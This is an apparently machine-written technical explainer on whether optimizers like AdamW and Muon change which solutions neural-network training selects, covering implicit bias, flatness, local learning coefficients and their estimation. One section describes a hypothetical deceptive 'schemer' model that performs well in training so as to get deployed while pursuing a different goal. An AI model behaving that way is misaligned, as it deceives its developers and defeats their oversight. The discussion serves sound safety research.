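# Whether the choice of optimizer changes which solutions and goals training selects

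## How training picks one solution among many that fit

A neural network is a function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training changes the weights until the network's outputs match a set of examples, and the optimizer is the rule that determines each change. Engineers have mostly chosen optimizers for speed. But a large network can fit the same examples in many different ways, and two optimizers may lead to different ones. It is an open question how much the choice of optimizer affects a finished model's behavior and goals, as well as its weights.

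### Why many weight settings fit equally well

The loss is a single number that measures how badly a network does on its training examples. For example, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss is high when it assigns low probability to the token that actually came next. We write $\theta$ for the list of all the weights and $L(\theta)$ for the loss. The gradient, $\nabla L(\theta)$, has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the loss would rise if only that weight increased slightly.

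A training run starts from small random weights. It then repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes the gradient on them, and uses the optimizer's rule to turn the gradient into a change in the weights. DeepSeek-AI (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4* that it trained its largest model on 33 trillion tokens in batches of at most 94.4 million tokens, which requires at least about 350,000 updates. Any set of weights with low training loss counts as a solution.

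*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) argues that picturing the loss as a bowl with one lowest point has misled the field, because the number of minima grows exponentially with the size of the network. If there were only one minimum, every optimizer that worked would end there and only the speed would differ.

Some of this multiplicity is harmless because different weights can compute the same function. Suppose a network with two weights outputs $a \cdot b \cdot x$, and the function that fits the data is $6x$. Then $a=2, b=3$ works, as does $a=1, b=6$ or any other pair on the curve $ab=6$. Swapping two hidden units along with their connections also reorders the weights without changing the function.

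Training examples may not determine which function a model learns. For example, suppose a model outputs $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and is trained on a single example with input $(2, 1)$ and target 5. Every pair of weights with $2w_1 + w_2 = 5$ has zero loss. Starting from $(0,0)$, gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to its gradient entry, so it travels along the direction $(2,1)$ and stops at $w = (2, 1)$. A rule that moves both weights by equal amounts travels along $(1,1)$ and, with small enough steps, stops at $w = (5/3, 5/3)$. Both solutions fit the training example exactly, but on the new input $(0,1)$ the first outputs 1 and the second about 1.67, and the training data gives no reason to prefer either answer.

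The toy example exaggerates how loosely training data constrains a language model. DeepSeek's largest model has 1.6 trillion weights and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about twenty per weight, and no language model gets its loss to zero. But even that much data leaves out most of the situations a model will meet later, so solutions that fit the data about equally well can still behave differently in those situations.

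Inductive bias is whatever makes a training setup end more often at one solution than at another that fits the data equally well. Architecture contributes to it, and so does the starting point. If the toy starts at $(0,5)$, where the loss is already zero, neither rule moves. The implicit bias of an optimizer is the part of inductive bias that comes from the update rule. Pascanu and colleagues want researchers to treat that part as a design choice on a par with architecture and data. They expect it to have much of its influence early in a run, while training still jumps between separate low-loss regions and has not yet settled into one.

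### The update rules

In what follows $g_t$ is the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate, a small number that scales the step. Gradient descent is the plainest rule:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Each weight moves in the direction that reduces the loss, and the weights with the steepest slope move furthest. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same formula but computes the gradient on a random batch of examples instead of the full training set, which takes less computation and adds noise. The variance of that noise is inversely proportional to the batch size.

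Adam keeps two running averages, one of the gradient and one of its square, entry by entry:

$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\eta\lambda)\,\theta_t - \eta\, \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

The squaring, square root and division work entry by entry, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the formula leaves out a correction for the first steps. Because the formula divides by the typical recent size of each weight's gradient, weights with small gradients move about as far as weights with large ones. With $\lambda = 0$ this is Adam, and with $\lambda > 0$ it is AdamW, which also shrinks every weight slightly toward zero at each step. Without the averaging and $\epsilon$, the fraction becomes $g_t/|g_t|$, the sign of each entry, so sign descent is a convenient stand-in for Adam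 in hand calculations.

Natural gradient descent (NGD) takes account of how the weights act together:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, F^{-1} g_t, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \log p_\theta(y|x)\, \nabla \log p_\theta(y|x)^\top\right]$$

Here $p_\theta(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to output $y$ on input $x$, and the average is over inputs and over outputs sampled from the model itself. $F$, the Fisher information matrix, measures how much the model's predictions change when the weights move, so NGD takes long steps in directions where the predictions barely change and short steps where they change a lot. But $F$ is impractically large, with about 280 trillion entries for a single 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix.

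Shampoo is an affordable relative. It treats the gradient of each weight matrix as a matrix $G_t$ and keeps one running average for its rows and one for its columns:

$$P_t = \beta P_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, G_tG_t^\top, \qquad Q_t = \beta Q_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, G_t^\top G_t$$

$$W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, P_t^{-1/4}\, G_t\, Q_t^{-1/4}$$

The optimizer shrinks updates in directions where recent gradients have been large and enlarges them where gradients have been weak. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the two averages together have about 34 million entries.

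Muon needs one more idea, the singular value decomposition. Any matrix $M$ equals $U\Sigma V^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ only rotate or reflect and the diagonal matrix $\Sigma$ holds the singular values, the factors by which $M$ stretches space along particular directions. Muon accumulates gradients with a momentum factor $\mu$ and then throws the stretch factors away:

$$M_t = \mu M_{t-1} + G_t = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad W_{t+1} = W_t - \eta\, UV^\top$$

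Muon takes a step of the same length in every direction present in the accumulated gradient, however weak the signal in that direction. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, point out that this is close to Shampoo. Without averaging, $P^{-1/4}$ is $U\Sigma^{-1/2}U^\top$ and $Q^{-1/4}$ is $V\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top$, so the Shampoo step reduces to $U\Sigma^{-1/2}\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2}V^\top = UV^\top$, which is the Muon step.

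### One gradient, three different steps

Suppose a 2 by 2 weight matrix has the gradient

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.1 \end{pmatrix}$$

If we ignore the learning rate and the minus sign, gradient descent steps by $G$ itself, so it moves thirty times as far in the first direction as in the second. Sign descent replaces both nonzero entries with 1. Muon sets both singular values to 1, and because $U$ and $V$ are both the identity matrix here, its step is the identity too. Sign descent and Muon therefore take the same step, so this gradient can't be used to tell them apart.

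Now rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees:

$$G' = \begin{pmatrix} 1.55 & 1.45 \\ 1.45 & 1.55 \end{pmatrix}$$

The singular values are still 3 and 0.1, but the strong and weak directions now run diagonally across the entries. Muon's step is again the identity, which is equally large in both directions. All four entries are positive, so sign descent's step is a matrix of four ones, whose singular values are 2 and 0, and it doesn't move in the weak direction at all.

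| Rule | Singular values of the step for $G$ | Singular values of the step for $G'$ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 3 and 0.1 | 3 and 0.1 |
| Sign descent | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Muon | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

So sign descent, unlike the other two rules, depends in this way on which axes the weights use. Real Adam averages over many past gradients and is rarely this extreme.

Real Muon uses a procedure called Newton–Schulz iteration, because computing the decomposition would be too slow. The procedure applies a polynomial to the matrix repeatedly, and each pass sends every singular value $s$ to $as + bs^3 + cs^5$. DeepSeek uses eight passes with $(a,b,c) = (3.4445, -4.7750, 2.0315)$ and then two with $(2, -1.5, 0.5)$. For the gradient above, the procedure first divides the matrix by its overall size, which turns the singular value 0.1 into 0.033. The first three passes raise it to 0.115,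 0.388 and 1.07. Over the next five it moves between roughly 0.7 and 1.1, and the last two bring it to 1.

### Four claims about what an optimizer changes

People who write that "the optimizer matters" may mean that optimizers reach different weights, different functions, different behaviour on new inputs, or different goals. Each claim needs its own evidence. Two models with different goals would normally differ in the other respects too, but a difference in weights, functions or behaviour does not show that two models have different goals.

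The rules above take different steps from the first update on, so different weights are to be expected, but the difference may mean nothing because of reorderings and trade-offs like $a \cdot b$. A better comparison uses a quantity that relabelling cannot change. In *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance*, Hernanz (2026) trained small language models from identical starting weights on identical batches. In these mixture-of-experts models, a router sends each token to a few of many sub-networks. With Muon on the main weight matrices, the first router's inputs for different tokens pointed in noticeably similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.4, compared with 0.07 under AdamW. This is a real internal difference, but it does not by itself make the models' outputs differ in ways a user would care about.

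Pascanu and colleagues trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another, with SGD, AdamW and Shampoo. The Shampoo network ended with the best average accuracy across all three versions because it forgot less of the earlier ones. Its internal representations also occupied fewer dimensions, even when all the networks started from the same weights. The difference in accuracy shows that the networks learned different functions. But it also means that they didn't fit the earlier data equally well by the end, so the experiment is not a clean example of selection among equally good solutions. Pascanu and colleagues present it as something closer to a thought experiment.

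*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) gives a cleaner example. Its toy network has seven input sources and seven output domains, connected by one shared layer. The task is to map the numbers 1 to 4, which each source encodes differently, to four fixed vectors. Training covers only 14 of the 49 pairings of source and domain. Plain SGD and a simplified Muon (exact decomposition, no momentum) both fit those 14 perfectly, but only the SGD network produces the right vectors on the 35 unseen pairings. The difference comes from the shared layer, where SGD found a solution of approximately rank 4, matching the four numbers, while simplified Muon used many more dimensions and in effect memorized the pairings. However, this is a small linear network, and Dragutinović and colleagues also found data on which Muon does better than SGD.

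These results don't show whether the choice of optimizer changes a model's goals. A network that maps four numbers to four vectors has no goals, and a wrong answer on a new input is usually just a mistake. Showing an effect on goals would require models whose behavior across many situations is best explained as pursuing a goal, and evidence that two optimizers with equal training loss produce models that pursue different goals. Benchmark scores are a poor substitute for that evidence. Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, trained models of 1.2 billion weights with AdamW, Muon and mixtures of the two. Models trained with Muon throughout pretraining and fine-tuning had an average benchmark score of 18.8, against 15.8 for those trained with AdamW throughout. The Muon models had already reached a lower loss in pretraining,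 so the gap doesn't separate the effect of a better fit from that of a different solution. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the two optimizers scored equally well, which is compatible with the models having the same goals or different ones.

An apparent effect of the update rule can turn out to be mostly an effect of the learning rate, and this problem affects all four claims. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, models seemed to do better if they continued training with the optimizer they had started on, but the advantage disappeared once every combination of optimizers had its own tuned learning rate. Hernanz found something similar. Muon made the load on the first set of sub-networks harder to balance, and halving Muon's learning rate removed about three quarters of that effect on the smaller model, although the shared direction in the router's inputs remained.

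### Why AI safety researchers care

The question interests safety researchers because the training loss might not distinguish an honest model from a deceptive one. In this debate, an honest model does well in training because it has the goal its developers intended. A deceptive model, also called a schemer, does well because good performance serves a different goal, for example by getting it deployed. If both gave the same outputs on every training example, the data could not determine which one training produces, and the result would depend on inductive bias. Researchers disagree about which model that bias favors. If the update rule contributes to the bias, a developer who switches from AdamW to Muon to save computing time may unintentionally change the odds of getting a deceptive model. This remains hypothetical, since none of the experiments above involves a deceptive model.

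### Optimizers behind large models in 2026

AdamW was the default for large language models for years, and the Llama and Qwen models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned were all pretrained with it. The default for open models has since shifted to Muon and its variants. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes a trillion-weight model trained with a variant called MuonClip. Z.ai used Muon for nearly all the weights of GLM-4.5 (*GLM-4.5*, 2025) and kept the same setting for its larger successor (*GLM-5*, 2026). DeepSeek's report confirms that it used Muon for most of DeepSeek-V4. Kimi (2026) announced another variant for the 2.8-trillion-weight Kimi K3, and *Motif 3* (2026) names Muon as the primary optimizer throughout training. Hernanz's October 2026 survey finds that most of the leading open mixture-of-experts models now use Muon. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra still uses AdamW.

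A model described as "trained with Muon" may use Muon for only some of its weights, for only part of training, or in a modified form. DeepSeek keeps AdamW for the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into vectors), the output layer and the normalization weights, among others. Some developers also leave the router on AdamW; the Qwen3.8-Flash-Next team did so after finding that Muon made it unstable early in training. MiMo-V2.6's developers switched most of its weight matrices from AdamW to a Muon variant partway through training. Among the variants, MuonClip adds a step that stops values inside the attention layers from growing too large, and Kimi K3's version updates each attention head separately. A result about standard Muon may not carry over unchanged to any of these setups.

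Developers cite efficiency as their reason for switching to Muon. DeepSeek reports faster convergence and more stable training. Khona and colleagues, at NVIDIA, found that Muon beat AdamW on models of up to 72 billion weights and continued to perform well at batches of 100 million tokens, where AdamW degraded. Any change in the kind of solution these models reach was a side effect. There is less evidence about closed models, and Dragutinović and colleagues mention only speculation that companies use Muon to train them.

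## What flatness and degeneracy measure

Two networks with the same training loss can differ in how much the loss rises when their weights change slightly. A solution is sharp if the loss rises a lot and flat if it barely rises. Researchers measure flatness in several ways, and two measures can disagree about which of two solutions is flatter.

### Curvature and the loss nearby

Let $\theta^*$ be a solution at a minimum of the loss, where the gradient is zero. After a small move $\delta$ the loss is approximately

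$$L(\theta^*+\delta) \approx L(\theta^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

The Hessian, $H$, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. For a model with $d$ weights, its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the loss along $d$ perpendicular directions. The two simplest measures of sharpness are the largest eigenvalue, $h_{\max}$, and the trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, the sum of all the eigenvalues.

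Two other measures describe how much the loss rises in a small ball of radius $\rho$ around the solution. The worst-case rise is the largest increase within the ball, and for small $\rho$ it is about $\frac{1}{2}\rho^2 h_{\max}$. The average rise over the ball is about $\rho^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)/(2(d+2))$. Some researchers add random noise to the weights instead. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) gives the average rise from this noise as about $\frac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(H)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise on each weight.

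Suppose solution A has 50 weights, with curvature 100 in one direction and zero in the other 49. Solution B also has 50 weights, with curvature 10 in every direction. In a ball of radius 0.1 the measures come out as follows:

| | Largest eigenvalue | Trace | Worst-case rise | Average rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.0096 |
| B | 10 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.048 |

A is ten times sharper than B in the worst case, but B is five times sharper on average.

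Two losses can have the same Hessian at a minimum but rise at different rates around it. The losses $w^4$ and $w^6$ have second derivatives $12w^2$ and $30w^4$, which are both zero at $w=0$, so the largest eigenvalue and the trace are zero for both. At $w=0.1$, however, the first loss has risen by $10^{-4}$ and the second by $10^{-6}$. The actual rise in loss within a ball around $w=0$ distinguishes the two, but its size depends on the ball's radius. Saghir, Raghavendra and colleagues (2024), in *NGD converges to less degenerate solutions than SGD*, warn that a zero Hessian doesn't imply a flat loss, because higher-order terms may remain. This matters in practice because most Hessian eigenvalues of networks trained with SGD are close to zero.

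### Degeneracy as the growth of a volume

A solution is degenerate if the loss stays constant in some direction or rises more slowly than quadratically. Singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures degeneracy by volume. Choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and let $V(\varepsilon)$ be the volume of weight settings near $\theta^*$ whose loss is within $\varepsilon$ of $L(\theta^*)$. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks toward zero,

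$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{m-1}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the local learning coefficient (LLC) and is unrelated to AdamW's weight decay $\lambda$. The whole number $m$ is the multiplicity, and $c$ is a constant. A lower $\lambda$ means more volume remains as the tolerance tightens, so the solution is more degenerate. Watanabe's original coefficient describes a whole model, and Lau and colleagues adapted it to a single solution.

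With one weight, the volume is a length. The loss $w^2$ is below $\varepsilon$ when $|w| < \varepsilon^{1/2}$, an interval of length $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda = 1/2$. For $w^4$, the length is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$, so $\lambda = 1/4$. In general, $w^{2k}$ gives $\lambda = 1/(2k)$, so the LLC distinguishes $w^4$ from $w^6$.

With two weights, the loss $w_1^2 + w_2^2$ stays below $\varepsilon$ inside a disc of area $\pi\varepsilon$, so $\lambda = 1$. Statisticians call such a minimum regular because it is an isolated point with positive curvature in every direction. A regular minimum with $d$ weights has $\lambda = d/2$.

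The loss $w_1^2w_2^2$ behaves differently. It is zero along both axes, and its low-loss region is a cross whose arms narrow toward their ends. On the square from $-1$ to $1$, the area where $|w_1w_2| < \sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is

$$V(\varepsilon) = 4\left[\sqrt{\varepsilon} + \int_{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}^{1}\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon}}{w_1}\,dw_1\right] = 4\sqrt{\varepsilon} + 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

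The exponent is $1/2$, and the single logarithm makes the multiplicity 2. The last column of the table gives the length or area at a tolerance of one millionth.

| Loss | Hessian at zero | $\lambda$ | $m$ | $V(10^{-6})$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0.002 |
| $w^4$ | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 0.063 |
| $w^6$ | 0 | 1/6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$ | 2 in both directions | 1 | 1 | 0.000003 |
| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 0 in both directions | 1/2 | 2 | 0.032 |

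The degenerate two-weight loss has about ten thousand times as much low-loss area as the regular one. Up to a constant, the degenerate loss is the loss of the network $a \cdot b \cdot x$ when the correct output is always zero. If the correct output is $6x$, the low-loss region is a thin strip along the curve $ab=6$, with $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = 1$.

*Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (Watanabe, 2022) gives rules for combining such cases. When a loss is a sum of terms in separate weights, their coefficients add, so $w_1^2 + w_2^4$ has $\lambda = 3/4$. When it is a product of such terms, its coefficient is the smallest of theirs, so $w_1^2w_2^4$ has $\lambda = 1/4$. The losses of real networks rarely separate in these ways. Mathematicians have exact coefficients for deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no nonlinear function between them.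 For many three-layer networks they have only upper bounds, including those in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026).

A solution can be flat without being degenerate. The loss $0.0001w^2$ has low curvature, and at a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ its low-loss interval has length 0.2, the same as for $w^6$. At a tolerance of $10^{-12}$, the interval has length 0.0002 for $0.0001w^2$ and 0.02 for $w^6$. Curvature affects only the constant $c$, and rescaling a weight changes the curvature without changing $\lambda$. However, $\lambda$ describes the limit of very small tolerances, which may not be the scale that matters for a real network.

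### Why researchers call flat solutions simple

The link between flatness and simplicity comes from the minimum description length principle. *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (Hinton and van Camp, 1993) explains that, under this principle, the best model of some data minimizes the combined length of a description of the model and a description of its errors.

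*Simplifying Neural Nets by Discovering Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1994) applied the principle to flatness. A network at a flat minimum takes fewer bits to send than one at a sharp minimum, because the sender can round many of the weights instead of specifying them precisely. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber put a box around each solution inside which the error stays tolerable. If $\Delta w_i$ is half the width of the box along weight $i$, describing the weights takes about $\sum_i -\log_2 \Delta w_i$ bits.

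Suppose a single weight lies between $-1$ and $1$, and we accept any loss up to a tolerance of $10^{-6}$. For the loss $w^2$, the acceptable weights fill a thousandth of the range, so specifying that interval takes about 10 bits. It takes about 5 bits for $w^4$ and 3.3 for $w^6$. Halving the tolerance adds half a bit for $w^2$, a quarter for $w^4$ and a sixth for $w^6$. These increments are the LLCs, and Lau and colleagues describe $\lambda$ informally as the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error.

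Hochreiter and Schmidhuber also built a training method that adds the number of bits to the loss. They tested it on a noisy two-class problem with 200 training examples, where the best possible classifier errs 9.27% of the time. In ten paired runs, ordinary training gave error rates 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that minimum, while the new method's were at most 0.25 points above it. The new method also left only one hidden unit active. Deliberately seeking flatness can therefore produce a smaller and more accurate network, but the result is only weak evidence about what an ordinary update rule does, because this method changes the loss.

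The original argument uses derivatives to measure boxes and doesn't handle degenerate solutions properly. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) extended it in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They proved that, for $n$ training examples, a suitable code is about $\lambda\log n$ longer than the shortest code available to someone who already knows the true distribution. They then rounded the weights of Pythia language models, the largest with 6.9 billion weights, to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss had risen by 0.5. Over much of training, the number of values a model needed to stay within that limit rose almost linearly with its estimated LLC ($R^2$ of at least 0.98). This is weaker evidence of a link than the high $R^2$ suggests, because both quantities mostly rise during training and each fitted line compares checkpoints of a single model.

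### Free energy and the odds between two solutions

Bayesian statistics turns the same volume into a probability. A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every weight setting $\theta$ instead of choosing one. It starts with probabilities called the prior and, after $n$ examples, multiplies each by $e^{-nL(\theta)}$, where $L$ is the average loss on those examples. Rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives the posterior.

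To find the posterior probability of a solution, we add up the weight settings around it. The factor $e^{-n(L(\theta)-L(\theta^*))}$ is close to 1 where the extra loss is well below $1/n$, and it falls quickly toward zero beyond that. The total is therefore roughly $e^{-nL(\theta^*)}\,V(1/n)$. Inserting the volume law with $\varepsilon = 1/n$ and taking minus the logarithm gives the free energy:

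$$F \approx nL(\theta^*) + \lambda\log n - (m-1)\log\log n$$

A lower free energy means a higher probability. Watanabe proves this formula up to terms that don't grow with $n$. For a regular model, $\lambda = d/2$, and the first two terms are the Bayesian information criterion, a standard score that penalizes models for each parameter.

The odds of solution A against solution B follow directly. If we leave out multiplicity and constants,

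$$\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \approx e^{F_B - F_A} \approx n^{\lambda_B-\lambda_A}\; e^{-n(L_A-L_B)}$$

If the losses are equal, the odds of A over B are $n^{\Delta\lambda}$, where $\Delta\lambda = \lambda_B - \lambda_A$. With a million examples, the odds are $10^{12}$ to one when $\Delta\lambda = 2$ and a thousand to one when $\Delta\lambda = 1/2$. These figures leave out constants that depend on the prior and the curvature, which could noticeably change the smaller figure. *Patterning* (2026) calls this selection between solutions inside one model "internal model selection".

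A small difference in loss can reverse the odds. If A has the lower $\lambda$ but a loss higher by $\Delta L$, the two solutions are equally probable when

$$n\,\Delta L = \Delta\lambda\,\log n$$

With $\Delta\lambda = 2$ and a million examples, the odds are even at $\Delta L \approx 0.000028$. For a fixed gap of 0.001, they are even at about 20,000 examples. With 1,000 examples the odds favor A, the simpler solution, by about 370,000 to 1, and with 100,000 they favor B, which fits better, by more than $10^{33}$ to 1. Urdshals and colleagues describe such reversals as phase transitions. As data accumulates, a slightly better fit on each example comes to outweigh the added complexity.

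At the scale of a modern language model, $\lambda$ determines which solution is favored only when the losses are almost exactly equal. If we treat each of DeepSeek-V4's 33 trillion training tokens as one example, a loss difference of about $2\times10^{-12}$ per token offsets a difference of 2 in $\lambda$. Solutions of a model that size might differ in $\lambda$ by far more than 2, but a loss difference of only about a millionth per token would offset even a difference of a million. The calculation is rough, partly because the theory requires independent examples and neighboring tokens aren't independent.

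The LLC also affects how well a Bayesian learner predicts. Watanabe shows that the learner's expected loss on new examples exceeds the best achievable loss by about $\lambda/n$. This result covers only new examples from the same source as the training data, so it doesn't predict how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations.

### What the odds leave out

The posterior in the free-energy formula depends on the model, the data and the prior, but not on the update rule, so it is the same whether a developer trains with SGD or Muon. An optimizer follows one path from its starting point and may not reach solutions in proportion to their posterior probability. The figure of $10^{12}$ is therefore not the odds that a training run ends at A. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls it a central open question whether this geometry predicts what gradient descent selects. Lau and colleagues suspect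 that the LLC also matters for SGD, but say its role is rigorously established only for Bayesian learning. If two optimizers reached solutions with systematically different LLCs, at least one of them would be departing from the Bayesian odds.

A low $\lambda$ also doesn't guarantee simplicity in the everyday sense. It means that the solution has few effective parameters, in that it behaves statistically like a regular model with $2\lambda$ weights. Another notion of simplicity is the length of the shortest program that computes the same function, known as Kolmogorov complexity. Lau and colleagues constructed a model in which the two come apart:

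$$f(x,w) = w^8 f_1(x) + (1-w^8) f_2(x), \qquad 0 \le w \le 1$$

Here $f_1$ is a simple function, such as $f_1(x) = x$, and $f_2$ is a large random lookup table. Near $w=0$ the model computes the table, and its squared error against the table grows as $w^{16}$, so $\lambda = 1/16$. Near $w=1$ it computes the simple function, and $\lambda = 1/2$. If the root-mean-square difference between the two functions is 1, 42% of all values of $w$ reproduce the table with a squared error below $10^{-6}$, while only about 0.01% reproduce the simple function that closely.

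Lau and colleagues admit that the example is contrived. The weights of a real network act more like source code than like a dial between two ready-made functions, so low $\lambda$ and short programs might go together in practice, but showing this would take separate evidence. The example was partly a reply to Skalse, who had argued that it is circular to explain networks' tendency to learn simple functions by a tendency toward low $\lambda$. The link between low $\lambda$ and a short description is even weaker for goals. In a given architecture, a goal that can be stated in one short sentence might require setting more weights precisely than a goal that takes a page to state.

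### Estimating the LLC of a trained network

Nobody can compute the low-loss volume directly in a space with billions of dimensions. Lau and colleagues instead estimate $\lambda$ by wandering around the solution and recording how much the loss rises. They sample weights with probability proportional to

$$\exp\left(-n\beta L(\theta) - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}\,\lVert\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\right)$$

The first term favors weights with low loss, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. The second keeps the samples near the solution, and a larger $\gamma$ holds them closer. The estimate is

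$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left[\text{average sampled loss} - L(\theta^*)\right]$$

This works because of the volume law. When $m=1$, the volume of weights whose extra loss is close to $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$. If we ignore the $\gamma$ term, the sampler multiplies this volume by $e^{-n\beta\varepsilon}$, and the average extra loss under the resulting distribution is exactly $\lambda/(n\beta)$. Multiplying by $n\beta$ recovers $\lambda$. For $w^2$ the average extra loss is $1/(2n\beta)$, and for $w^4$ it is $1/(4n\beta)$. The usual choice is $\beta = 1/\log n$. Watanabe's *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012) proves that, with this choice, the average of $nL$ matches the free energy to leading order.

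In practice the sampler is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which resembles SGD with added noise:

1. Start at the trained weights $\theta^*$ and record their loss.
2. Compute the gradient on a random batch of examples.
3. Take a small step that combines a move down the gradient, a pull back toward $\theta^*$ and random noise.
4. Record the loss and repeat from step 2, thousands of times if the budget allows.
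5. Discard the early samples, during which the loss is still climbing from its starting value.
6. Average the remaining losses, subtract the loss at $\theta^*$ and multiply by $n\beta$.

With a million examples, $n\beta$ is about 72,000, so an average rise of 0.001 gives an estimate of about 72.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, and the estimates closely tracked the known values. Most other networks have no known value to check against, so the team compares estimates only between related models and doesn't draw strong conclusions from a single estimate.

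### What makes the estimate unreliable

The step size matters most. If it is too small, the sampler hardly leaves its starting point and the estimate is too low, sometimes close to zero. If it is too large, the sampler becomes unstable and the estimate is too high. *From Global to Local* (2025) reports that plain SGLD can then produce plausible but wrong values without obvious warning. A version that adapts the step size for each weight is more stable, and when the step size is too large, it fails visibly by returning NaN (not-a-number) values.

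The pull toward the solution also affects the result. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes an experiment that kept the trained model fixed and changed only the sampler, and the estimate varied systematically with $\gamma$. A short calculation shows why. A direction with curvature $h$ should add $1/2$ to the LLC, but it actually adds

$$\frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{n\beta h}{n\beta h+\gamma}$$

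Urdshals and colleagues used $n\beta = 30$ and $\gamma = 300$ for the Pythia models, so a direction with curvature 1 adds only about 0.05 to the estimate. The estimate therefore largely misses directions that are gently curved but not degenerate. This may partly explain why their estimates were in the hundreds for models with up to billions of weights, values they call unrealistic. They also found that the estimates depend on $\beta$, although in theory that dependence should cancel, and that the standard choice of $\beta = 1/\log n$ was too small for stable sampling.

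The method also assumes that the solution is at a minimum. If it isn't, the sampler can drift to weights with lower loss than the starting point, and the estimate can be negative, which is impossible for a true LLC. Large models usually don't meet this assumption, because their developers stop training while the loss is still falling. Saghir and colleagues estimated the LLC after every pass through the data, although they note that the theory covers only models that have converged. Estimates made before convergence don't measure the volume exponent in the definition, though they may still track something useful about training.

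Researchers still choose sampler settings largely by eye. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) describes tuning them mainly by inspecting plots of the loss during sampling, until one setting works at every chosen checkpoint. This is harder when comparing solutions from two optimizers, because both need the same settings for their LLCs to be comparable, but a step size that suits a gently curved solution may be unstable at a sharply curved one. Part of any measured difference in LLC could then come from the sampler.

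*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) uses a method that doesn't require sampling. It finds a direction that the network has stopped using, moves the weights along it, and measures how quickly the model's predictions become sensitive to further movement. The rate at which this sensitivity grows gives the direction's order $k$, and its coefficient is $1/(2k)$. On a trained five-layer linear network, the method recovered the expected order of 5. It works only after such a direction has formed, and it gives a total for the whole network only when researchers know how the separate directions combine.

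## What survives a change of parameters

Flatness is a property of a network's weights, but generalization depends only on the function those weights compute. Suppose a network has two weights, its output is $ab$, and the correct output is 1, so the loss is $L = \frac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2$. Every point on the curve $ab=1$ has zero loss and computes the same function. The Hessian at such a point is

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} b^2 & 1 \\ 1 & a^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

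The Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and $a^2+b^2$, so the largest eigenvalue equals the trace. At $(1,1)$ the trace is 2, and at $(10, 0.1)$ it is 100.01. The second solution is about fifty times sharper, although the two networks always give the same output. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is $1/2$ at both points.

### The rescaling argument

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, used this kind of example against the idea that flatness explains generalization. Their argument has three premises:

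1. Many networks use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative numbers with zero and leave positive ones alone. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. We can therefore multiply one layer's weights by $\alpha$ and divide the next layer's by $\alpha$ without changing the function.
2. Two networks that compute the same function do equally well on new inputs.
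3. Rescaling changes the usual measures of flatness. It divides the second derivatives for the first layer by $\alpha^2$ and multiplies those for the second layer by $\alpha^2$.

So any minimum with a nonzero Hessian has an equivalent whose largest Hessian eigenvalue is as large as we like. If a flat solution generalizes well, some extremely sharp one does too, so sharpness alone can't make a network generalize badly.

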